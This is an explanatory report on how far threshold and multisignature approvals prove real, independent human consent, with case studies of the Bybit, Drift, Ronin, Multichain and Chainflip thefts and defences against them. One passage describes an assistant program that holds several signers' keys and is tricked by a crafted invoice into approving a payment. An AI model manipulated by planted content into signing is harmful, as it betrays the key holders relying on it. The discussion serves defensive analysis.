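Cryptographers call the basic guarantee unforgeability. For an m-of-n rule, it means that nobody with fewer than m key shares can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages. It assumes that the group generated its shares securely, that the software follows the design and that problems such as the discrete logarithm stay hard.

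What counts as "new" is harder to define when several people sign. Suppose a group uses a 3-of-5 rule, and an attacker has stolen one share and controls the coordinator. One honest member approves a payment, and the other three never see it. The attacker has only two of the three contributions needed and should not be able to produce a signature. But the security definition in most earlier research did not require this, as Bellare, Crites and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures*, because it stopped counting a signature as a forgery once a single honest member had signed the message. A stricter definition requires contributions from at least m − c honest members, where m is the threshold and c is the number of shares the attacker holds. In this example, two honest members must sign. Bellare and colleagues proved that BLS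 meets the stricter definition.

A FROST signature is better evidence of consent than a BLS signature, because enough honest members must have answered the same signing request. With BLS, an attacker could collect Ann's contribution in January and Ben's in June, then combine them, since each contribution depends only on the message and the member's key share. FROST replies to separate requests can't be combined into a valid signature. Connolly and colleagues advise against a faster variant of FROST because it doesn't guarantee that the members who start signing are the ones who finish.

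Even ordinary FROST doesn't guarantee that everyone named in a request took part. A corrupt coordinator can list an honest member, invent that member's commitments and still complete the signature if enough others answer. The coordinator's list of participants is therefore weak evidence of who approved.

These results concern signing schemes studied alone. *UC4Free! Existing Threshold Signatures are UC Secure* (2026) extends the guarantees for several existing schemes, including BLS and Schnorr types, to larger systems that run other protocols alongside them. But no such proof covers the people who hold the shares.

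### Did m different people act?

One person can hold several shares, a thief can use a stolen one, and a server can sign without anyone present. Organizations usually start with identity proofing, checking each holder's documents or meeting the holder in person before registering their public key. This depends on the checker being honest and careful, and on the holder not passing the key to someone else later.

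A personhood credential is a more private alternative. An issuer confirms that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and the holder can later prove they have one without giving their name. This can stop one person from registering as seven if the issuer catches duplicates. People can still lend or sell their credentials, and seven real people may all take orders from the same employer.

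Cryptography is better at proving that one party holds two keys than that different parties hold them. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) describes "key-coupling", a proof that a single party knows two private keys in full. A cryptocurrency owner could use it to show a tax authority that coins moved between two accounts without changing owner. A quorum needs proof that its keys have different holders. The lack of a key-coupling proof doesn't show this, because someone who secretly held two of the keys would decline to produce one.

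A gate can also require evidence that a person was present at each signing. Many signing devices support hardware attestation, in which a key installed by the manufacturer signs a statement about the device and the keys generated inside it. A gate can use this statement to reject any key that doesn't come from a model that never exports keys and requires a touch, PIN or fingerprint for every signature. This means trusting the manufacturer, as PTI trusts Thales, and assuming that nobody has extracted the manufacturer's attestation key.

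The check at the device also has weaknesses. A PIN identifies someone only if nobody else knows it, and PTI publishes the PIN for its smart cards. A fingerprint reader accepts any finger that the owner has registered, including a colleague's.

Some holders may also let software sign for them. Suppose Ben gets forty routine payment requests a week and gives his key to an assistant program, with instructions to sign any payment under $10,000 to a known supplier. Ben has consented to a rule, but the gate receives the same signature it would get if he had studied the invoice. If three of the five holders use the same program, one cleverly written invoice could trick it into signing with all three keys, a common-cause failure that would produce a valid quorum.

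Requiring a touch would stop the program from signing unattended, though Ben might habitually press the button whenever it lights up. Giving the program its own key would be more honest. The gate could then accept that key for small payments, require human holders' keys for the rest and record which approvals came from software.

### Did they understand, and could they refuse?

A signing device often receives only a digest or a string of encoded instructions. If the holder relies on a computer screen to explain it, anyone who controls that computer can show one action and request a signature on another, as the thieves who emptied Bybit's wallet did. A trusted display, which is a screen controlled by the signing device itself, helps if the device's firmware accurately translates the instructions into words the holder understands. Most people can't work out what they are approving from a string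 of 64 hexadecimal characters, even if the string is correct.

Software on each member's computer can run some of the checks that Connolly and colleagues recommend, such as confirming that a message is properly formed and allowed by the group's policy. When the group signs a digest, members can ask for the original data and compute the digest themselves. Even then, a member may approve an accurate description of the message without reading it.

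A signature also looks the same whether the holder signed freely, for money or under threat. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in elections. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) recounts how Benaloh and Tuinstra objected to electronic voting systems that gave voters a cryptographic receipt, because a vote buyer could demand the receipt before paying. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson later showed that removing receipts was not enough to prevent coercion.

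Multisignatures produce this kind of receipt. Ann's signature proves to a briber or blackmailer that she did what they asked. A threshold signature hides her contribution from the public, but a coercer who controls the coordinator can still check her reply.

According to Kelkar and colleagues, coercion-resistant election systems mainly either let voters show a coercer a fake key or let them vote again later. A quorum could borrow both ideas. A duress PIN would appear to work normally while silently alerting the other holders. This works only if the coercer can't tell the PINs apart and someone responds to the alarm in time. A time delay would let Ann sign under threat and cancel later, if she gets free before the delay ends. Neither would do much for an employee who approves a transfer because she is afraid of losing her job.

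### How old is the approval?

A signature doesn't become invalid with age. The root zone signatures that PTI withheld in 2020 contained dates that limited when resolvers would accept them, but an approval without dates could remain usable for years.

Safe's running number, also called a nonce, prevents someone from using the same approval twice. (It is public, unlike the secret nonces in FROST.) The number alone doesn't prevent someone from using an old approval for the first time, as long as that approval's number is still next in line. An expiry date in the signed message prevents this, if the gate's clock is right.

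Expiry dates don't show when the holders signed, and any signing time they write in the message could be false. A gate can get better evidence by sending an unpredictable number with each request and requiring the holders to include it in what they sign. The signatures must then have been made after the request. The holders' decisions may still be older, because an assistant program can sign a new request using instructions they gave it a year ago.

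### Keys that holders rent out

Key encumbrance lets a holder sell or lend part of a key's power without giving anyone the key. This breaks the assumption made so far that someone who can sign with a key either controls it or has stolen it.

The usual tool is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's data even from the computer's owner. The chip can also attest to which program it is running, so a stranger can remotely verify the program's rules.

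Suppose Ann holds one key in a company's 3-of-5 quorum, and Mallory wants to control how she votes on one supplier's contracts. Ann generates her key inside an enclave running a program that signs as Mallory directs on those contracts and as Ann directs on everything else. Mallory checks the enclave's attestation that it is running this program and starts paying her. Neither of them can take the key out or break the agreement, and the company sees an ordinary public key and ordinary signatures. Ann could get a similar result without special hardware by secretly dividing her key among several people who would sign only under agreed conditions.

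Hacking Distributed described how to do this on a large scale. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages shared money through smart contracts, and its members usually vote on proposals. A "Dark DAO" is a hidden cartel that buys those votes. Each seller runs a wallet inside an enclave and can still spend from it normally. During a vote, the wallet votes as the buyer wishes and sends a receipt to another enclave, which arranges payment.

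The cartel can hide its size from everyone, including its organizers. It can also wait to act until it has enough votes to win, so a failed attempt can leave no trace. Identity checks don't help, because someone with a verified identity can still run the special wallet.

In 2018 this was only a design. Intel, whose chips had the necessary features, would have had to license the software, and flaws in the chips might have exposed the scheme. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built the first working version in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). It used enclaves on the Oasis Sapphire blockchain to buy votes in DAOs on Ethereum. They considered Dark DAOs a realistic future danger but not a current one, because a few large holders dominated most DAOs, so mass bribery was unnecessary.

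*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega et al., 2024) extends the idea from votes to whole accounts. Its wallet platform keeps an account's private key in an enclave and lets several people use the account under agreed rules. The apparent owner can therefore rent out or share the account without outsiders knowing.

Two of their examples involve multisignature groups. In the harmless one, a member delegates low-risk approvals to an assistant. If Ben did this with his payment program, the enclave could enforce the $10,000 limit even if someone tricked the program, so this would be safer than giving the program the key. The gate would still not detect that Ben had delegated anything.

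In the other example, members secretly coordinate a theft. Normally, a holder who wants to rob a 3-of-5 wallet has to approach two others, either of whom might report the plan. This risk is one of the main practical obstacles to collusion. An enclave could remove it by accepting keys from willing members without revealing who had joined, and doing nothing until it had three. It could then sign the transfer and divide the money. If only two members joined, the honest ones might never find out about the attempt.

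Rented keys also make old approvals more dangerous. Someone who rents a key for a day can sign a message with no expiry date and use it after the rental ends, unless the enclave's program refuses to sign such messages.

### Can a holder prove that a key is free of hidden limits?

Asking Ann to sign a random challenge doesn't reveal whether her key is encumbered, because the enclave will sign it for her. Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger test called a proof of complete knowledge. It shows that someone could obtain the whole key in readable form and use it for anything.

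Their simpler version uses one enclave to rule out another. Ann gives her key to a published enclave program, which checks that the key matches her public key, can show it to her on demand, and attests to both. A hidden enclave that held the key would have to release it in readable form to pass. This assumes that nobody can run the published program inside another enclave. Someone who has broken the enclave's security can also fake the attestation, and researchers have found serious flaws in Intel's enclaves.

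The other version uses Bitcoin-mining chips, which compute hashes far faster than an enclave can but accept only unencrypted input. Ann must solve a series of hash puzzles, each within a short time limit. Each attempt includes a reply to a challenge, similar to a signer's reply in FROST, and she will almost certainly have to try several challenges before she finds a solution.

Suppose Ann's share is 2, as before, and she uses the secret nonce 5. Her reply to challenge 2 is 5 + 2 × 2 = 9, and her reply to challenge 5 is 5 + 5 × 2 = 15. Anyone who sees both replies entering the chip can compute the share as (15 − 9) / (5 − 2) = 2. In FROST, reusing a nonce would expose her share to attackers, but here it guarantees that Ann can recover her key. The verifier sees only one reply for each nonce and learns nothing about the key.

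Kelkar and colleagues tested this with an outdated mining machine that cost about $100. The prover had 12 seconds for each of 12 puzzles and had to solve enough of them. They calculated that even a cheater with 10,000 fast processors would have a negligible chance of passing. Checking a proof on Ethereum took about 7.6 million units of computation, which cost roughly $118 at October 2023 prices. A gate running on an ordinary server would avoid that fee.

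In *SPoCK*, D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) aim to remove the need for mining hardware. The prover must compute hashes one after another, so far fewer are needed for meaningful security. Computing them in sequence is especially hard for a group that has divided the key among its members, because each step takes further rounds of messages. A memory-intensive variant protects better against enclaves.

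Complete knowledge deters vote buying because Ann could recover her key and vote differently, so the buyer can no longer be sure of an exclusive deal. This works only if the buyer cannot tell whether she has recovered the key. Otherwise, the buyer could refuse to pay anyone who had.

This protection is weaker for a quorum. If Mallory pays Ann to withhold approval, the deal is unenforceable because Ann can still sign with her own copy of the key. But if Mallory wants an approval, a second copy of the key in an enclave is enough, even though Ann also has one. The secret theft would therefore still work even if every member had passed the test. A time delay would help only if Ann changed her mind and used her copy to cancel.

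The proof also doesn't show that Ann is the person with the whole key. She could let someone else run the test on another machine. Kelkar and colleagues think voters would avoid this because the same key often controls their own money. Someone whose key only approves other people's actions has less reason to be careful.

Proofs of complete knowledge also conflict with keeping keys inside HSMs, because they require the key to be available in readable form, where malicious software might copy it. Attested devices that never export keys and require a touch for each signature therefore seem better for a quorum that approves important actions. Ann could still sell her approval, but she would have to press the button herself each time. The devices must not let their owners install programs, since a custom program could hide the same kind of deal inside the device.

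### What a gate can conclude

The table assumes that the gate has already found the signature valid.

| Claim | Status | Basis, or the closest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least m shares or keys contributed to a signature on this exact message | Proved by the signature | Sound mathematics and software, and securely generated keys |
| Nobody has altered the message since | Proved by the signature | The same |
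| The holders' keys signed after the gate's request | Supported by added evidence | An unpredictable number from the gate, included in the message |
| Each key is in a device that never exports it | Supported by added evidence | Attestation, if the maker is honest and the device unbroken |
| Someone was present at each device | Supported by added evidence | A touch, PIN or fingerprint check |
| Different people registered the keys | Supported by added evidence | Identity proofing or personhood credentials, if the issuer is careful |
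| Each device displayed the real action | Supported by added evidence | A trusted display with honest firmware |
| Someone can use the whole key without restriction | Supported by added evidence | A proof of complete knowledge |
| Only the registered holder decides what the key signs | Not provable by cryptography | Attested devices that require a touch make hidden delegation harder |
| Each holder understood the action | Not provable by cryptography | Interviews, or written reasons for approving |
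| Each holder was free to refuse | Not provable by cryptography | Duress signals and time delays give holders a chance to object |
| The holders decided independently | Not provable by cryptography | Investigation of their employers, finances and contacts |

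## How have real signers been led to approve the wrong action?

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 and about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, in 2026, apparently without copying any private keys. Both times, enough authorized key holders signed an action they had not meant to approve.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a wallet supplied by Safe that required three signatures. It was a cold wallet, meaning the keys stayed offline in hardware wallets, small devices that store a key and sign with it. The signers prepared and reviewed payments on Safe's website.

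The Bybit theft began at Safe, where one of the few developers with high-level access downloaded a program posing as a stock-investment simulator on 4 February 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers took over the developer's laptop and stole temporary login tokens for Safe's cloud account, which let them bypass its multi-factor login. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports that they operated inside the account from 5 to 17 February, keeping to the developer's working hours to avoid notice. On 19 February they altered the code of Safe's website.

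The website went on working normally for Safe's other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the code did when a Bybit signer approved a payment from the cold wallet:

1. It saved a copy of the payment.
2. It replaced the payment with a different instruction.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's hardware wallet to be signed.
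4. It restored the original payment and attached the signature on the replacement.

The last step made the proposal look ordinary to the next signer. Safe's server evidently accepted a signature that did not match the payment attached to it. Safe has since added a check for such mismatches.

On 21 February, three Bybit signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer. The instruction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet and moved no ether, although Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the altered code as changing the ether's destination.

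A Safe wallet is a small contract that holds the money, stores the address of a main program, and passes every request to that program. An option called delegatecall also lets the wallet run code from any other contract as if it were its own, so that code can change what the wallet has stored. The attackers' contract had a function named "transfer", like the standard function for sending tokens, but it replaced the main program's address with the address of a program the attackers had written, which the wallet used from then on.

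The attackers submitted the signatures themselves, since the contract lets anyone submit valid signatures, and emptied the wallet of 401,347 ether and other tokens. The malicious code disappeared from Safe's website two minutes after the theft, but investigators found copies in Chrome's stored files, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025).

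### What Bybit's signers saw

The code recovered after the Bybit theft explains how it could happen without a break-in to Bybit's own systems, because the signers' browsers loaded the code from Safe. According to Bybit, the security firms Sygnia and Verichains also found no sign of such a break-in. Before this evidence emerged, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested on the day of the theft that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices.

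Rivas and colleagues conclude that the website showed every signer the intended transfer. The hardware wallets received the replacement instruction, and what they displayed depended on the model. Some support EIP-712, a standard for signing structured messages, and would have listed the instruction's fields, including a destination, an amount, an operation number and a long string of hexadecimal characters. Others would have required blind signing. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

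A signer who checked could have noticed that the amount was zero and the operation number was 1, for delegatecall, instead of the usual 0. However, Bybit had legitimately used delegatecall to move another token on 14 January, so even an attentive signer might have thought the request was normal.

Most of Bybit's controls did what they were supposed to do:

| Control | What it achieved | Why the theft succeeded anyway |
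|---|---|---|
| Hardware wallets | The attackers never obtained a private key | They only needed signatures, and the signers supplied them |
| Three required signatures | The contract would have rejected two | One altered website misled all three signers |
| The wallet contract | It checked the signatures correctly | It would run any instruction that a quorum signed, even one replacing its own program |
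| Bybit's network security | Investigators found no intrusion | The signers relied on a website outside the network |

Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) say in *The Bybit Incident* that the detection system of their employer, the security company Check Point, flagged the transaction as a critical attack in real time. By then the transaction was already on the blockchain, so the alert came too late. They also criticize Safe for collecting signatures outside the blockchain instead of having signers vote on the blockchain itself. Public votes might have given an outsider time to notice something odd, but signers voting through the same altered website would still have been deceived.

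### The Drift theft

Drift ran an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Its Security Council had five members, and any two of them could change the exchange's administrator, list new assets or alter withdrawal limits.

In autumn 2025, people claiming to represent a trading firm approached contributors to the Drift exchange at a conference. Drift (2026) says they kept up the relationship for six months, met contributors in person in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They also shared software, as trading firms often do. Drift's preliminary finding was that one contributor may have been compromised through a code repository and another through a test version of a wallet app.

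The attackers then collected approvals in advance. A Solana transaction normally refers to a recent block and expires after about 90 seconds. A "durable nonce" replaces that reference with a value stored in a special account, so the signed transaction stays valid until someone with authority over the account changes the value. Custodians use this feature to sign offline, but a signer who makes a mistake cannot wait for the approval to expire.

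BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) pieces together the last ten days from public transactions and Drift's own timeline:

- **23 March:** Four durable nonce accounts appeared, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attackers. At least two members had by then signed transactions that would not expire.
- **27 March:** Drift moved to a new council configuration because a member was changing. This made the collected approvals useless.
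- **30 March:** Another durable nonce account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. The attackers again had the two approvals they needed.
- **1 April:** Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, the attackers submitted two signed transactions, one right after the other. The first proposed a new administrator and approved the proposal. The second added the other approval and carried it out.

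As administrators, the attackers made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, at a price they controlled. They raised the withdrawal limits, borrowed real assets against the token, and took them out in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec put the loss at $285 million, based on the attackers' withdrawal account. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put it at $295 million. Drift paused the exchange at 18:31 UTC, nearly two and a half hours after the takeover.

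The council change on 27 March cancelled the first approvals but still hurt Drift. The new configuration had no time delay, and Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* says that Drift removed an existing one that day. The threshold does not seem to have fallen, since BlockSec treats two approvals as enough both before and after the change. BlockSec also says that members expect administrative requests during such a change, which makes a false one harder to notice.

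### What Drift's signers saw

Accounts of the Drift theft disagree about how the attackers got the two approvals. In its first statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Drift referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" and said there was no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the backup words that can rebuild a wallet's keys. BlockSec suspects phishing or misleading requests and says the keys were not compromised. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against technical failures in crypto projects but not against phishing or malware, writes that the attackers used infected devices to obtain the approvals, and elsewhere calls the event a key compromise. It also dates the signing to months before the theft, but the earliest on-chain evidence is from 23 March, nine days before the theft.

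These accounts are mostly consistent if malware on the members' computers changed or misdescribed what they were signing. Collins (2026) reports in *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* that every council member used a cold wallet and that such devices show complex Solana instructions as raw hexadecimal. The members therefore probably approved the transactions themselves, on devices that could not show them what the transactions did.

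Less is known about what Drift's signers saw on their screens when they signed. Investigators recovered the code that deceived Bybit's signers, but Drift said that the attackers had wiped their chats and malicious software during the theft. Stocktwits' *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach* quotes the chief technology officer of Ledger, which sells hardware wallets, as saying only that the signers "may have believed" the operation was legitimate. Drift's June 2026 update says that Mandiant, the security firm it hired, concluded that a North Korean group was responsible, but it does not describe the signers' screens. Misrepresentation is the most likely explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker than in Bybit's case.

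### Radiant and WazirX

Radiant Capital, a lending platform with a 3-of-11 rule, lost about $50 million in October 2024. The attackers posed as a known contact and sent malware in a file over a messaging app, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. By Radiant's account, the infected computers showed three developers ordinary transactions while their hardware wallets signed malicious ones. The developers had simulated the transactions they saw and found nothing wrong.

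WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost more than $200 million in July 2024 from a wallet that required signatures from four of six keys. Its staff held five of the keys, and Liminal, the company whose website they used to manage the wallet, held the sixth. The staff signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet, much as at Bybit. WazirX said that this transaction differed from the one shown on Liminal's website. Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems and suggested that WazirX's computers had been compromised.

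### Many signers, one description

A quorum protects against deception only if the signers can make mistakes independently. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of fooling any given signer, the chance of fooling three independently is one in a thousand. But if all three read the same false description and none of them checks it against anything else, the chance is close to one in ten, and adding a fourth signer barely changes it.

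Bybit was close to this second situation. Its three signers had separate keys and devices, but they all relied on one website to see what they were approving, and their devices did not show the transaction in a readable form. The website was therefore a source of common-cause failure. WazirX was in the same position if its own account is right. At Radiant, the attackers infected the signers' individual computers, but every screen showed the same false transaction details.

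Drift's case is more mixed, because the attackers seem to have targeted contributors one at a time. Nexus Mutual argues that a 3-of-5 rule would have changed the outcome. The attackers would have had to deceive one more member, but they took only three days to replace the approvals they lost on 27 March. A higher threshold would probably have delayed them, and might have exposed them if the third member had been more suspicious, but it would not have given any member a better way to check a request.

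### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

**Readable signing** means that the hardware wallet describes the action in words. EIP-712 labels the parts of a message but cannot explain an instruction nested inside it, and Bybit's attackers put theirs in a nested instruction. Collins supports ERC-7730, a standard under which projects publish plain-language descriptions of their contracts' functions for wallets to display. The attackers' contract would presumably have had no such description, so the standard would have saved Bybit only if the device had refused to sign without one. The same is true of WazirX. At Drift and Radiant, the signers handed over control of their own projects' programs, which a device could have described plainly as a change of administrator or owner. However, no such standard existed for Solana at the time of the Drift theft.

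**Recomputing the digest** is an easier check. Under ERC-8213, which Collins and his colleagues proposed, the hardware wallet shows a 32-byte digest of the transaction. The signer calculates the expected digest on a separate device and compares the two. This should have exposed the Bybit theft at the first signature, because the digest of the transfer shown on the website would not have matched the digest of the replacement. It should also have worked at Radiant, and at WazirX if the website and the signed transaction differed as WazirX said.

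But matching digests only show that both devices have the same data. If the attackers sent Drift's members a harmful transaction with a false explanation, a second device given that transaction would have produced the same digest. The signer has to build the transaction from what the group decided, for example a recipient and amount confirmed by phone. Someone also has to compare the digests every time, even after dozens of routine transfers.

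A second interface could have stopped the Bybit theft even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. If one of the three signers had prepared the message with different software, that person would have signed the genuine transfer, and the attackers would have had only two signatures on their replacement. Barda and colleagues call for checks through several independent channels for this reason. But the second interface must come from a different supplier and run on a different machine. At Radiant, the malware could also have falsified another website opened on the same computer.

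**Simulation** runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows what would change. For Bybit, it would have shown the wallet's main program being replaced, but only if the signer had simulated the data sent to the hardware wallet instead of the payment shown on the website. Radiant's developers simulated the wrong data because their computers gave it to them, and WazirX's signers would have faced the same problem. Simulation is also less useful for transactions that can be submitted long after they are signed. The second Drift transaction approved a proposal that the first one created, so simulating the second alone in March would presumably have produced an error instead of a warning.

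**Limits on what may be signed** can protect a wallet even when the signers notice nothing wrong. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only a simple contract that could send ether and tokens. Without delegatecall, the attackers' instruction would have failed however many people signed it. A similar limit would have blocked the method used against WazirX. Attackers could still have tricked signers into approving an ordinary payment to the wrong address, but a list of permitted recipients would have made that harder. Such a wallet is less flexible, since its owner has to move the money to a new contract to add a feature.

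Drift and Radiant could have delayed the administrator changes that ruined them, though they could not have banned such changes, because a project sometimes needs them. Nexus Mutual suggests a delay of 24 to 48 hours, which would have given Drift time to cancel the takeover if someone with the power to stop it had been watching. An expiry date on approvals would also have hampered these attackers by forcing them to use each approval soon after getting it, but it would not have helped Bybit, whose attackers used the signatures immediately.

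Drift's recovery plan adopts several of these measures, including dedicated signing devices, delays with alerts for critical instructions, and no more use of durable nonces. Solana's developers may remove durable nonces for everyone. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) describes a draft, published on 5 November, that would require every transaction to refer to a recent block. Custodians who sign offline would have to change how they work.

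For a gate that handles a few important approvals a day, limits and digests from independently built software look like the best combination. The limits let the gate refuse whole classes of action without relying on anyone's attention, which leaves the signers fewer kinds of request to check. The same quorum must not be able to change the limits, or at least not quickly. Drift had withdrawal limits on 1 April, but its attackers raised them using administrator powers they had gained through two signatures.

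## When have supposedly separate keys been under one control?

The attackers at Bybit and Drift had to deceive several signers. Attackers don't need to do that if one company or person controls enough of the keys. An m-of-n rule has a nominal threshold of m, but its effective threshold is the smallest number of separate parties who together control m keys, which can be as low as one.

The clearest cases involve bridges, which move cryptocurrency between blockchains. A bridge locks a customer's coins on one blockchain and issues tokens of equal value on another. It releases the coins when someone returns the tokens. The locked coins can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a quorum of key holders often decides when to release them.

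### One company with four validators

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, ran the game on a blockchain called Ronin. Withdrawals from Ronin's bridge needed approval from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine, and a separate organization, the Axie DAO, ran another.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how Sky Mavis gained access to the fifth validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

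Attackers later phished a Sky Mavis employee and used that access to reach the company's four validators. They used the old permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and its staff discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

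Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight and replaced its own validators. It blamed the theft on the small number of validators and planned to expand to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if different parties control them. If Sky Mavis had run 12 validators under an 11-of-21 rule, the same break-in would have given the attackers a quorum.

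### Five keys in one company's storage

Three months after the Ronin theft, the blockchain company Harmony lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge. Halborn, a security firm, describes the bridge's rule as 2-of-5, though some other accounts give it as 2-of-4. The FBI attributed both thefts to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The Record's *FBI* reports the attribution in Harmony's case.

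Harmony stored the keys itself. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the company said it had encrypted them with both a passphrase and a key management service, and that no single machine could read more than one. Attackers who got inside the company still decrypted several of them, including the ones they used to sign the withdrawals.

According to Liminal, the wallet company involved in the WazirX case, an outsider had already pointed out the low threshold. An investor known as Ape Dev had warned that an attacker who got two owners to sign could take up to $330 million. The threshold of such a wallet is public, but the blockchain does not record whether one company stores all the owners' keys.

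Harmony then moved to a 4-of-5 rule, according to an update from its founder reproduced by the pseudonymous writers Royalty#3684 and hamzat_iii#5660 (2022). An attacker would now have to decrypt two more keys than before. If Harmony still stored all five, however, one company could still meet the threshold alone.

### Servers in one person's account

Multichain, another bridge, used threshold signatures, with the key shares on several servers. *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (Mohamed Faizal, 2024), a Singapore High Court judgment, records a customer's claim that Multichain's user agreement described the servers as "incapable of one-person control".

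Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. In a July announcement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the team said it had contacted the server operators and learned that their access keys no longer worked. The team said all the servers ran in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could open, and that the police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and backup phrases.

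Multichain therefore had several operators, but they all depended on an account that one person, Zhaojun, controlled. In June his family logged in to the account using information on his home computer, and let engineers use that computer to repair parts of the service. On 7 July someone moved more than $127 million of customers' assets to unknown addresses. Zhaojun's sister told the team that the account showed a login from the Chinese city of Kunming. On 9 July she moved the remaining assets to her own addresses, saying she wanted to preserve them. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts this second transfer at about $107 million. Police detained her on 13 July, and Multichain shut down without publicly establishing who had made the first transfer.

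Multichain did not defend the Singapore case, so the judgment relies mainly on the customer's account, though the central fact about the servers comes from Multichain itself. The judge made no finding on whether Multichain had misrepresented its security.

Moving the servers to separate accounts might not have been enough. A security advisory, Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain*, describes a flaw that the firm reported in December 2022. One malicious operator could recover the whole key by taking part in a single signing.

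### Separate machines with the same software

A theft from Chainflip in November 2026 shows how shared software can defeat a high threshold even when the keys have no common owner. Chainflip, which exchanges assets between blockchains, requires 100 of its 150 validators to sign, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*.

According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker registered as a new validator on 20 November. The attacker's validator never joined the active group, but existing validators accept network connections from anyone who registers. Chainflip believes the attacker used these connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library, run code on the validators' machines and copy their key shares. Chainflip replaces its key every three days, but the first theft came less than 20 hours after the registration. The attacker took about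 $12.6 million in all.

A monitoring program posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. The company was still evaluating that program, which had given false alarms, and had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff. A team member raised the alarm an hour after the theft began.

Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step. If its account is right, this was a common-cause failure, because the same method worked on multiple machines.

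### Counting parties instead of keys

The effective threshold is the number of parties it takes to control at least m holders, counting from the party that controls the most. The same count, with n − m + 1 as the target, gives the number of parties needed to block.

Sky Mavis controlled four of Ronin's nine validators and five other parties controlled one each, assuming that the Axie DAO and the other four owners were all independent of one another.

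| Situation | Fewest parties who can act | Fewest parties who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, if nine parties had run one validator each | 5 | 5 |
| 5-of-9, with Sky Mavis running four | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with the Axie DAO's old permission | 1 | 2 |
| 8-of-9, with Sky Mavis running four and no permission | 5 | 1 |

Sky Mavis and any one other party could approve a withdrawal, so the 5-of-9 rule effectively required only two parties. With the old permission, Sky Mavis could approve one alone. The permission did not help Sky Mavis block withdrawals, because it let the company get the DAO's validator to sign but not stop that validator from signing. A group should therefore count who can make keys sign separately from who can stop them from signing.

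An 8-of-9 rule would have made theft much harder, but Sky Mavis alone, or a failure affecting only its machines, could then have stopped every withdrawal.

Sky Mavis ran four validators, exactly the limit given earlier for devices from one vendor, which left no margin for a forgotten permission. If no party had run more than two validators, an attacker would have needed to compromise at least three parties.

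### A test for independence

Key holders who look independent in one respect may depend on the same party in another. Multichain's servers, for example, had different operators but one cloud account. A group can check for this by asking several questions about each holder and looking for answers that more than one holder shares.

| Question | What a shared answer makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
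| Who employs or pays the holder? | An employer can order several holders to sign, or dismiss those who refuse | Sky Mavis controlled four validators |
| Who hosts the key or the server? | The host, or a thief inside it, can use or disable several keys | Harmony stored its bridge's keys, and Multichain's servers were in one account |
| Who supplies the equipment and software? | One flaw can expose several keys | Chainflip's validators used the same networking library |
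| Who advises the holder on what to approve? | Several holders can make the same mistake | Bybit's signers relied on one website |
| Who can arrest the holder or seize the equipment? | One government can stop several holders from acting, and may obtain their keys | Chinese police detained Zhaojun and took his devices |
| Who else may sign for the holder? | Someone can collect approvals without the holder's involvement | Sky Mavis kept the Axie DAO's permission |

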